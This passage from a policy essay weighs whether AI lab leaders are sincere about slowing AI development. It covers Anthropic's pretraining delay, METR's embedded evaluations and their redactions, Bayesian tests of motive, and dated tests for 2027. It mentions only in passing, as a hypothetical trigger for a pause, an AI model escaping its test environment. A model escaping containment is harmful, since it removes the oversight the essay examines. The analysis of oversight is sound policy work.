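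The formula also helps explain why Häggström's figure for six generations of Claude, 6 × 14 = 84 days, is so much bigger. He assumed no progress during each wait, which amounts to setting *o* to zero. With *o*/*n* at 2/3, six generations lose 28 days. That matches the AI Futures Project's four weeks, though partly by luck, since the two estimates end at different points. Häggström meant his assumptions to favour Anthropic, and says six generations may be a gross overestimate, but he still considered 84 days hopelessly inadequate.

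The six-week delay gains so little time because Anthropic didn't stop its research. Its staff can keep finding better training methods and improving existing models, then use what they learn when the run starts in January. The delay also happens only once, while the waiting period would apply to every new model.

### What the lab pays and what the world gets

Amodei called six weeks very substantial because the leading labs are so close together. According to Ortutay, he added that American labs are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If Anthropic leads its American rivals by three months, six weeks is about half its lead.

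This is hard to reconcile with an estimate of two or three days. If Anthropic's research has barely slowed, its research lead has barely shrunk. The two figures are consistent only if Amodei means Anthropic's lead in released products. A product released six weeks late may lose six weeks of sales, even if the lab's research was delayed by only three days.

People who argue over whether Anthropic's sacrifice was large often confuse how much a delay hurts the lab with what it does for everyone else. The harm to the lab determines whether the delay is evidence of sincerity, since a bluffing lab would refuse a delay only if it would lose more from it than it would gain from being believed. The effect on everyone else determines whether the world is safer. The labs' actions this autumn differ a good deal on both measures.

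| Act | Main cost to the lab | Benefit to everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay | Later sales of the next model | Two or three days, and better-guarded models |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait, if it lasts | Slower research after each new model | Perhaps two to four weeks |
| OpenAI's pause of 20 September to 1 October | Up to 11 days of frontier training | At most 11 days, and stronger containment |
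| Anthropic's 18,000 security fixes | Staff time | Models that are harder to steal |

The security fixes may give the public the most benefit for the effort involved, but they are almost no evidence of Anthropic's sincerity, because any company would want them. OpenAI's 11-day pause may have set back its research more than Anthropic's six weeks did, because OpenAI stopped all frontier training. The pause is still weaker evidence of sincerity, because OpenAI had less choice.

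Rivals widen the gap between what a lab sacrifices by slowing down and what the world gains. Suppose Anthropic would reach some dangerous capability in 300 days and OpenAI in 310. If Anthropic alone slows down by 28 days, OpenAI gets there first, and the world gains only ten days although Anthropic gives up 28. If both slow down by 28 days, the world gains 28. A lab in second place could prove its sincerity by making an enormous sacrifice and still not delay the danger.

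The early rise in Anthropic's shares on 30 November nearly doubled by the end of the day, to $14.57, or 15.9 per cent, according to Ortutay. At about 18 billion shares, that added roughly $260 billion to the company's value. Other news that day may explain part of the gain, but investors didn't behave as though losing six weeks was an enormous sacrifice for Anthropic.

The pretraining delay probably hurt Anthropic, though less than Amodei suggested. The 14-day wait would be more convincing if he had promised to keep it for a fixed number of models.

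### Can embedded evaluators check a lab?

Evaluators don't delay anything themselves, so their value depends on whether people can trust their reports. Critics think the arrangement with METR is close to a sham.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026), published four days after Amodei's first essay, argues that it is not, partly because METR isn't independent. METR itself says that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works from a research centre that also houses some lab staff. The labs also give METR free use of their models, which Gyges estimates is worth millions of dollars. Gyges adds that METR grew out of an organisation funded by the charity now called Coefficient Giving, whose main donors have invested in Anthropic. Coefficient's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, works at Anthropic and is married to its president,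 Daniela Amodei. METR also received $10 million through a RAND programme that Coefficient had funded. Gyges suspects that the donors expected the money to go to METR, but admits to having no proof.

The other complaints are about size and power. When Gyges wrote, METR had about 35 employees and Anthropic had thousands. Anthropic can also end the arrangement at any time, whereas a bank can't dismiss its supervisors.

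Karpf also points out that Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. If evaluators earn a fifth of what the Anthropic employees they work beside earn, he expects them to apply for jobs there eventually. If they earn the same, he thinks somebody with a stake in Anthropic will probably be paying them. He compares the arrangement to Enron's relationship with Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved the energy company's fraudulent accounts.

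Some of the concerns about METR's independence have good answers. METR announced in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, so it can afford to hire and depends less on any one donor. It has also contradicted Anthropic in public despite its friendship with the company's staff. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

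The evaluators also found that Anthropic's public account was neater than its private one. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two versions of the company's August report. Publicly, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Privately, its central estimate was just below two, and it thought the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated that one of the private indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Anthropic's public sentence was defensible, but nobody outside the company could have known from it how close it was to being false. This was a useful finding, and a captured evaluator would have left it out.

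The stronger objection is that Anthropic removed much of the evidence for METR's main conclusions. It let METR publish the conclusions themselves freely, although before the October announcement some had feared it would block unwelcome ones. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens by disclosing that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said the material could help other developers go faster. Both a company that wants the field to slow down and one that merely wants to stay ahead would have a decent reason to keep such material secret.

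The missing evidence matters because METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before is very uncertain. METR wouldn't have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or three times, Bot Mutiny reports, and got 1.4 when it used models from every developer. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the current speedup. Irene Solaiman, the head of policy at Hugging Face, said in October that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes. Nobody can repeat an analysis of data that Anthropic has withheld, so readers have to take METR's word for which end of the range to believe.

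Liam Byrne, who chairs a British parliamentary committee, wrote to Anthropic on 27 November about the report and asked for the basis of the redactions. Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland replied on 4 December that the company could not give the committee the full report or the missing information (White, 2026), so the committee too has to rely on six visitors whom Anthropic chose. She accepted that withholding them "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that Anthropic was still assessing.

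But the redactions may be less of a problem for verifying a slowdown than for assessing risk. A rival who wants to know whether Anthropic kept its new model away from capabilities research for 14 days needs only a yes or a no, which METR can give without revealing how the model works. METR will also be working inside OpenAI, so it could in principle check both sides of an agreement. It would need a wider brief at OpenAI, because its first assessment there covers a single training run.

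Karpf is right that METR has little power over Anthropic. Bank supervisors can do their job because the law places them in banks and punishes banks that obstruct them. METR can only publish its findings and hope that Anthropic would be too embarrassed to remove it. Amodei seems to accept this point, since his November principles would write embedded evaluators into law.

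## What conduct would tell the readings apart

METR can report whether Anthropic kept a promise, but not why Anthropic made it. To judge a lab leader's motives, outsiders have to ask how likely each of his company's acts would be if he were mainly making a genuine offer, hedging, promoting his product or shielding his company from competitors. An act that is equally likely under all four readings is no evidence for any of them.

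The table below applies this to 11 acts. "Expected" means a lab with that main motive would more likely than not do it, given the chance. "Unexpected" means the probability is below one in four, and "neutral" covers everything in between. The marks are rough judgements, made on the assumption that the lab gives up something noticeable by acting.

| Act | Genuine offer | Hedging | Hype | Moat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
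| Slowing alone while ahead | Neutral | Unexpected | Unexpected | Unexpected |
| Slowing alone while behind | Neutral | Neutral | Neutral | Neutral |
| Naming a trigger and a date for its own slowdown | Expected | Unexpected | Neutral | Neutral |
| Publishing figures on computing and on internal use of its models | Expected | Unexpected | Expected | Neutral |
| Backing a law that binds the leader hardest | Expected | Unexpected | Unexpected | Neutral |
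| Opposing a law that would impose what it asked for | Unexpected | Expected | Expected | Unexpected |
| Letting evaluators publish without a veto | Expected | Neutral | Neutral | Expected |
| Letting evaluators block a model | Neutral | Unexpected | Unexpected | Unexpected |
| Signing a contract with penalties, if rivals sign too | Expected | Unexpected | Unexpected | Neutral |
| Keeping a promise after a rival breaks the same one | Neutral | Unexpected | Unexpected | Unexpected |
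| Repeating the call once attention has passed | Expected | Unexpected | Neutral | Neutral |

Hedging is the easiest motive to detect, because a hedger avoids anything that critics could check or that might take effect. A moat-builder is much harder to tell from a sincere leader, since both want strict rules to pass. The main difference is that the moat-builder won't accept a rule that burdens his own company more than it burdens rivals, unless it also keeps newcomers out. Because of that exception, his mark for backing such a law is neutral.

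A company's opposition to a law is strong evidence of insincerity only if the law matches what the company asked for. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes Florida's attempt to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails. OpenAI has called for independent assessment, but it could sincerely oppose an order that bound it but not its rivals. It would not have that reason to oppose a law that covered every lab.

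*Trump’s AI stance is politically toxic* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Anthropic said in September that AI now "leads" more than a quarter of its research and development. Rivals and governments need figures like this to agree on a limit, but the same figures may also excite investors. Figures on how much computing power a lab uses for research would be more useful for verification and less effective as advertising.

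A trigger has to be something outsiders can see, so a change in Amodei's beliefs about safety doesn't qualify. A lab could set a visible trigger by saying, "We will stop training if our model escapes its test environment twice in a month."

Even a sincere lab might refuse to let evaluators block its models, because agreeing would expose it to a risk its rivals had not accepted, and the evaluators might be wrong. Lifland supports giving the government this power, but he thinks contested judgement calls are unavoidable because the science of risk assessment is so immature. A lab is behaving consistently if it refuses to give a private evaluator this power but accepts a government agency that has it over every lab.

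No lab has signed a contract with penalties. The accord of 29 September is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*), so a company can abandon it without owing anyone money. The absence of a contract is weak evidence about motives while antitrust law makes one dangerous to sign. A lab's refusal to sign a text that regulators had approved would be much stronger evidence.

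### Popular tests that fail

The best-known test is David Sacks's dare to the labs to slow down voluntarily, but a sincere lab could fail it. In *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, Martin writes that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI wants to slow down without some assurance that the other won't take advantage. Without that assurance, a lab that would slow down if it had it and a lab that would never slow down will both keep racing.

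Some sincere labs would race on purpose. Under Plan C in *Against SURA* (Alexander, 2026), a lab with a six-month lead would not use any of it to slow down today, because the lab would expect to learn most about alignment from AI that is almost superintelligent.

Racing is weak evidence of insincerity, but slowing down alone would be strong evidence of sincerity. Suppose that 30 per cent of sincere labs in the lead would slow down alone, compared with 5 per cent of insincere ones. An observer who initially thinks a leading lab is 50 per cent likely to be sincere should raise that to 86 per cent if the lab slows down (0.30/0.35), but lower it only to 42 per cent if the lab keeps racing (0.70/1.65). Sacks treated slowing down and racing as equally conclusive.

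Admirers of the lab leaders are wrong to count endorsements of Amodei's essay as evidence of sincerity, because posting a sentence on X was about equally easy whatever a leader's motive. A sincere leader would endorse the essay because he agreed with it, and a hedger would do so to avoid standing out. A promoter could use it to imply that his own models were alarmingly powerful, and a moat-builder would endorse it because he welcomed the rules.

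Asking whether the leaders are honest about the danger doesn't help either. Hashim, Irwin and Ford report a September poll in which 60 per cent of voters thought AI executives were "telling the truth about real dangers". The voters may be right, but a leader can describe a danger truthfully in order to sell shares or get a rival regulated.

A delay looks like better evidence, if outsiders can tell that it was one. StanislavKrym (2026) posted Amodei's announcement on the forum LessWrong in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. A reader called Archimedes asked whether it might be "safety-washing", since Anthropic could have just finished pretraining some models and planned to spend the next weeks on post-training anyway. Another reader replied that somebody inside would expose this. That is plausible, but the embedded evaluators could settle the question sooner. The delay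 was real if METR has seen a plan from before the decision with a start date in November.

This uncertainty is also why slowing down while behind has four neutral marks. A lab whose training run has gone badly can claim that it slowed down out of caution.

Share prices don't help tell the readings apart either. AI stocks fell in the week after Amodei's first essay, according to Martin, which could support the sincere reading, but Anthropic's shares rose on the day of his second, which could support the cynical one. The timing of the second essay is slightly more useful. It appeared less than two weeks after Anthropic's stock market debut, as Lotz notes, which was too late to raise the price at which the company sold its shares.

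General support for regulation is no better a guide, because a law's effect depends on its text. In October, Anthropic could truthfully say that it wanted a federal AI law. But Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, whom Hashim cites, thought the company's draft would probably make it even harder to get a court order against a dangerous model.

### A worked example

We can express these judgements as numbers with Bayes' rule. The updated probability of a reading is its prior probability multiplied by the chance of seeing the act if that reading is true, divided by the sum of these products for all four readings. The figures below are illustrative and assume that exactly one reading describes the main motive.

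Suppose an observer has no idea why a lab leader wants a slowdown, so she gives each reading a probability of 0.25. The leader endorses Amodei's essay. She thinks a sincere leader would do this 90 per cent of the time and the others 80 per cent of the time. The probability of a genuine offer becomes

(0.25 × 0.9) / (0.25 × 0.9 + 3 × 0.25 × 0.8) = 0.225 / 0.825 ≈ 0.27.

The endorsement has moved her by about two percentage points. Then the leader publicly supports a law that binds his own company hardest, because it is in front. She thinks the chance of this is 0.6 for a genuine offer, 0.1 for hedging, 0.2 for hype and 0.3 for a moat. The new probability is

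(0.273 × 0.6) / (0.273 × 0.6 + 0.242 × 0.1 + 0.242 × 0.2 + 0.242 × 0.3) = 0.164 / 0.309 ≈ 0.53.

| Main motive | Prior | Chance of endorsing the essay | After the endorsement | Chance of backing the law | After backing the law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine offer | 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.27 | 0.6 | 0.53 |
| Hedging | 0.25 | 0.8 | 0.24 | 0.1 | 0.08 |
| Hype | 0.25 | 0.8 | 0.24 | 0.2 | 0.16 |
| Moat | 0.25 | 0.8 | 0.24 | 0.3 | 0.24 |

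Backing the law nearly doubles the probability of a genuine offer and almost rules out hedging. It leaves the probability of a moat about where it was, but that result assumes a moat-builder would back the law only 30 per cent of the time. An observer can test this assumption by reading the bill closely, which is more informative than listening to speeches. If the bill would also shut out start-ups, so that a moat-builder would back it 60 per cent of the time, the probability of a genuine offer is 0.164/0.382, or about 0.43, and that of a moat rises to 0.38.

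Declining to back the law is also evidence. A sincere leader has a 0.4 chance of declining, and the others have chances of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, so a refusal lowers the probability of a genuine offer from 0.27 to about 0.16.

The result also depends on the starting probability. A cynic who gave a genuine offer a probability of 0.10, and split the rest equally, would reach 0.27 after both acts. She and the first observer would still disagree, but both should have moved a long way in the same direction.

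The method goes wrong if it counts the same evidence repeatedly. If the leader endorsed pacing five times and the observer treated each occasion as new evidence, she would reach 0.38 even though he had sacrificed nothing. Someone who has already said something gives up almost nothing by repeating it, at least while people are still listening.

### Mixed motives

A leader can support a law both because it makes AI safer and because it burdens his rivals, and there may be no answer to which is his true motive. Suppose the safety benefit is worth 3 to him, the burden on rivals is worth 4, and complying costs his company 5. He supports the law because the combined value of 7 exceeds the cost. Neither motive alone would outweigh the cost, so people who attribute his support to conscience and people who attribute it to greed are both right.

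His response to an amendment would reveal more than his original support did. If legislators made compliance cheaper for small rivals, so that the burden on them was worth only 1 to him, the law would be worth 4 to him and he would stop supporting it. A leader who valued the safety at 6 would support both versions. Outsiders learn most when a leader's motives favor different choices, and legislators can create that conflict by removing whatever would benefit the company and seeing whether it still supports the bill.

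This would also explain the uneven record that Mowshowitz sees at Anthropic. A company with a real but limited concern for safety would make some sacrifices and refuse larger ones. For a rival or a government, knowing how much the company will sacrifice is more useful than knowing its motive.

### The person and the company

A chief executive can be sincere and still run a company that won't slow down. Martin makes this point about Anthropic and OpenAI, because both had a strong market incentive not to hold back. He adds that AI investment may reach 2.5 per cent of American GDP next year, so a decision that hurt these companies could affect the whole economy. That gives politicians as well as shareholders a reason to object.

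A leader controls his own donations and shares and can resign, so those choices are evidence of his own views. A board resolution, a budget for safety research or a signed contract is better evidence of what the company will do. A sincere leader whose board overruled him could say so publicly, though he might lose his job for it. If a leader never explains why his company does less than he says he wants, outsiders can't tell whether he lacks the power to change it or doesn't mean what he says.

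Greg Brockman's personal donations to Leading the Future, which campaigns for light regulation, are evidence about him more than about OpenAI. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that the super PAC received no new donations in the quarter before the midterms. Brockman therefore gave it nothing in those months, but neither did anyone else, so his pause may not reflect a change of mind. A large donation to either side in 2027 would be easier to interpret.

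Promises also pass to successors who didn't make them. Someone deciding whether to rely on a promise therefore needs three probabilities: that the leader means it, that his company will let him keep it, and that it will survive a change of leadership. If these are 0.53, 0.6 and 0.85, the chance that a sincere promise gets made and kept is

0.53 × 0.6 × 0.85 ≈ 0.27.

So a promise may be likely to fail even if the leader who made it is probably sincere. Penalties can improve the last two numbers, because they bind the company no matter who runs it. They would also hold some companies to promises their leaders never meant, an effect this calculation leaves out.

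### Dated tests for 2027

Several events in the coming months will give outsiders a chance to apply these tests.

| Date | Event | Would favour a genuine offer | Would favour another reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Deadline for six companies to hire outside auditors | Auditors who may publish their findings | Auditors who report only to management: hedging |
| January 2027 | Earliest start of Anthropic's delayed pretraining | METR confirms the security work first, or Anthropic extends the delay and explains why | Training starts with no account of what has improved: hedging |
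| 31 January | Minimum standards due for companies' internal controls | Standards that some of the six don't yet meet | Standards that describe what all six already do: hedging |
| About mid-February | The White House task force's 120-day clock runs out | Labs have reported their own incidents promptly | Journalists or victims reveal the incidents first: hedging |
| About mid-March | Apollo's four months inside OpenAI end, if they began when it signed | OpenAI lets Apollo publish an embarrassing finding with its evidence | Heavy redactions: hedging |
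| During 2027 | Congress considers the three frontier AI bills | Support for limits on the pace of progress, even after amendments that help rivals | Support only for the parts that burden newcomers: moat |
| During 2027 | California considers new safety proposals | Labs that already admit evaluators support compulsory ones | The same labs lobby against them: hedging |
| When Anthropic finishes its next frontier model | The 14-day wait applies for the first time | METR confirms the wait, and Anthropic promises to repeat it | Anthropic decides that the model doesn't "advance the frontier": hedging |
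| Before and after OpenAI's share offering, expected in 2027 | Altman speaks to investors | He forecasts lower revenue because of a slowdown | His warnings stop once the shares are sold: hype |

The White House deadlines are the most precisely dated tests, but also some of the weakest. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the six companies have also set January dates for board reviews. Missing one of these deadlines would reveal more than meeting them all, because a company that can't hire an auditor on time is unlikely to give up part of its lead.

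Stan (2026) writes in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the task force began work in mid-October by telling labs to report incidents and warning that it would not tolerate "a failure to take responsibility". Prompt reports would be good for safety, but they would be weaker evidence of a lab's motives than reports made before the warning, because labs are now under pressure to report.

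Anthropic's training run is a better test because the company chose the terms. Starting in January would not break any promise, so the test is whether Anthropic explains what it was waiting for. An evaluator could report on progress in security and alignment without publishing anything that would help a thief.

Votes in Congress would be the clearest test, but they may not happen. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Lau and colleagues report that Republican senators also blocked attempts that month to fast-track two AI safety bills. The odds of a vote improve when the Democrats take control in January, though President Trump could still veto any bill they pass.

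A company risks little by endorsing a bill that is unlikely to pass, so its conduct will be most informative when a bill looks likely to pass. Observers should then compare the amendments its lobbyists request with its chief executive's essays. Federal lobbying reports for the first quarter, due on 20 April, will list the bills a company lobbied on but not which side it took. Legislators could provide that information by publishing the amendments companies request.

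The SAFE AI Act offers a way to test the labs' sincerity before most of its rules would apply. Hashim and colleagues note that the Commerce Secretary would almost immediately gain the power to issue emergency halting orders. A lab leader who believes his own warnings about the coming year should especially want that provision.

California may test the labs' sincerity sooner. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the state's proposals, announced in November, include emergency shutdowns and independent monitors inside the labs. Anthropic and OpenAI have both voluntarily invited outsiders in, so they would struggle to explain why a legal requirement was unreasonable. They could fairly object if the monitors were unqualified, or if the state wanted to publish details that would help other developers go faster.

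The same article reports that some people expect full recursive self-improvement as early as next summer. If they are right, tests that produce results in the autumn will come too late to help a government or a rival decide whether to trust the labs. Any leading lab could begin Irving's limited pause in January, without waiting for Congress, and see within weeks whether the others followed.
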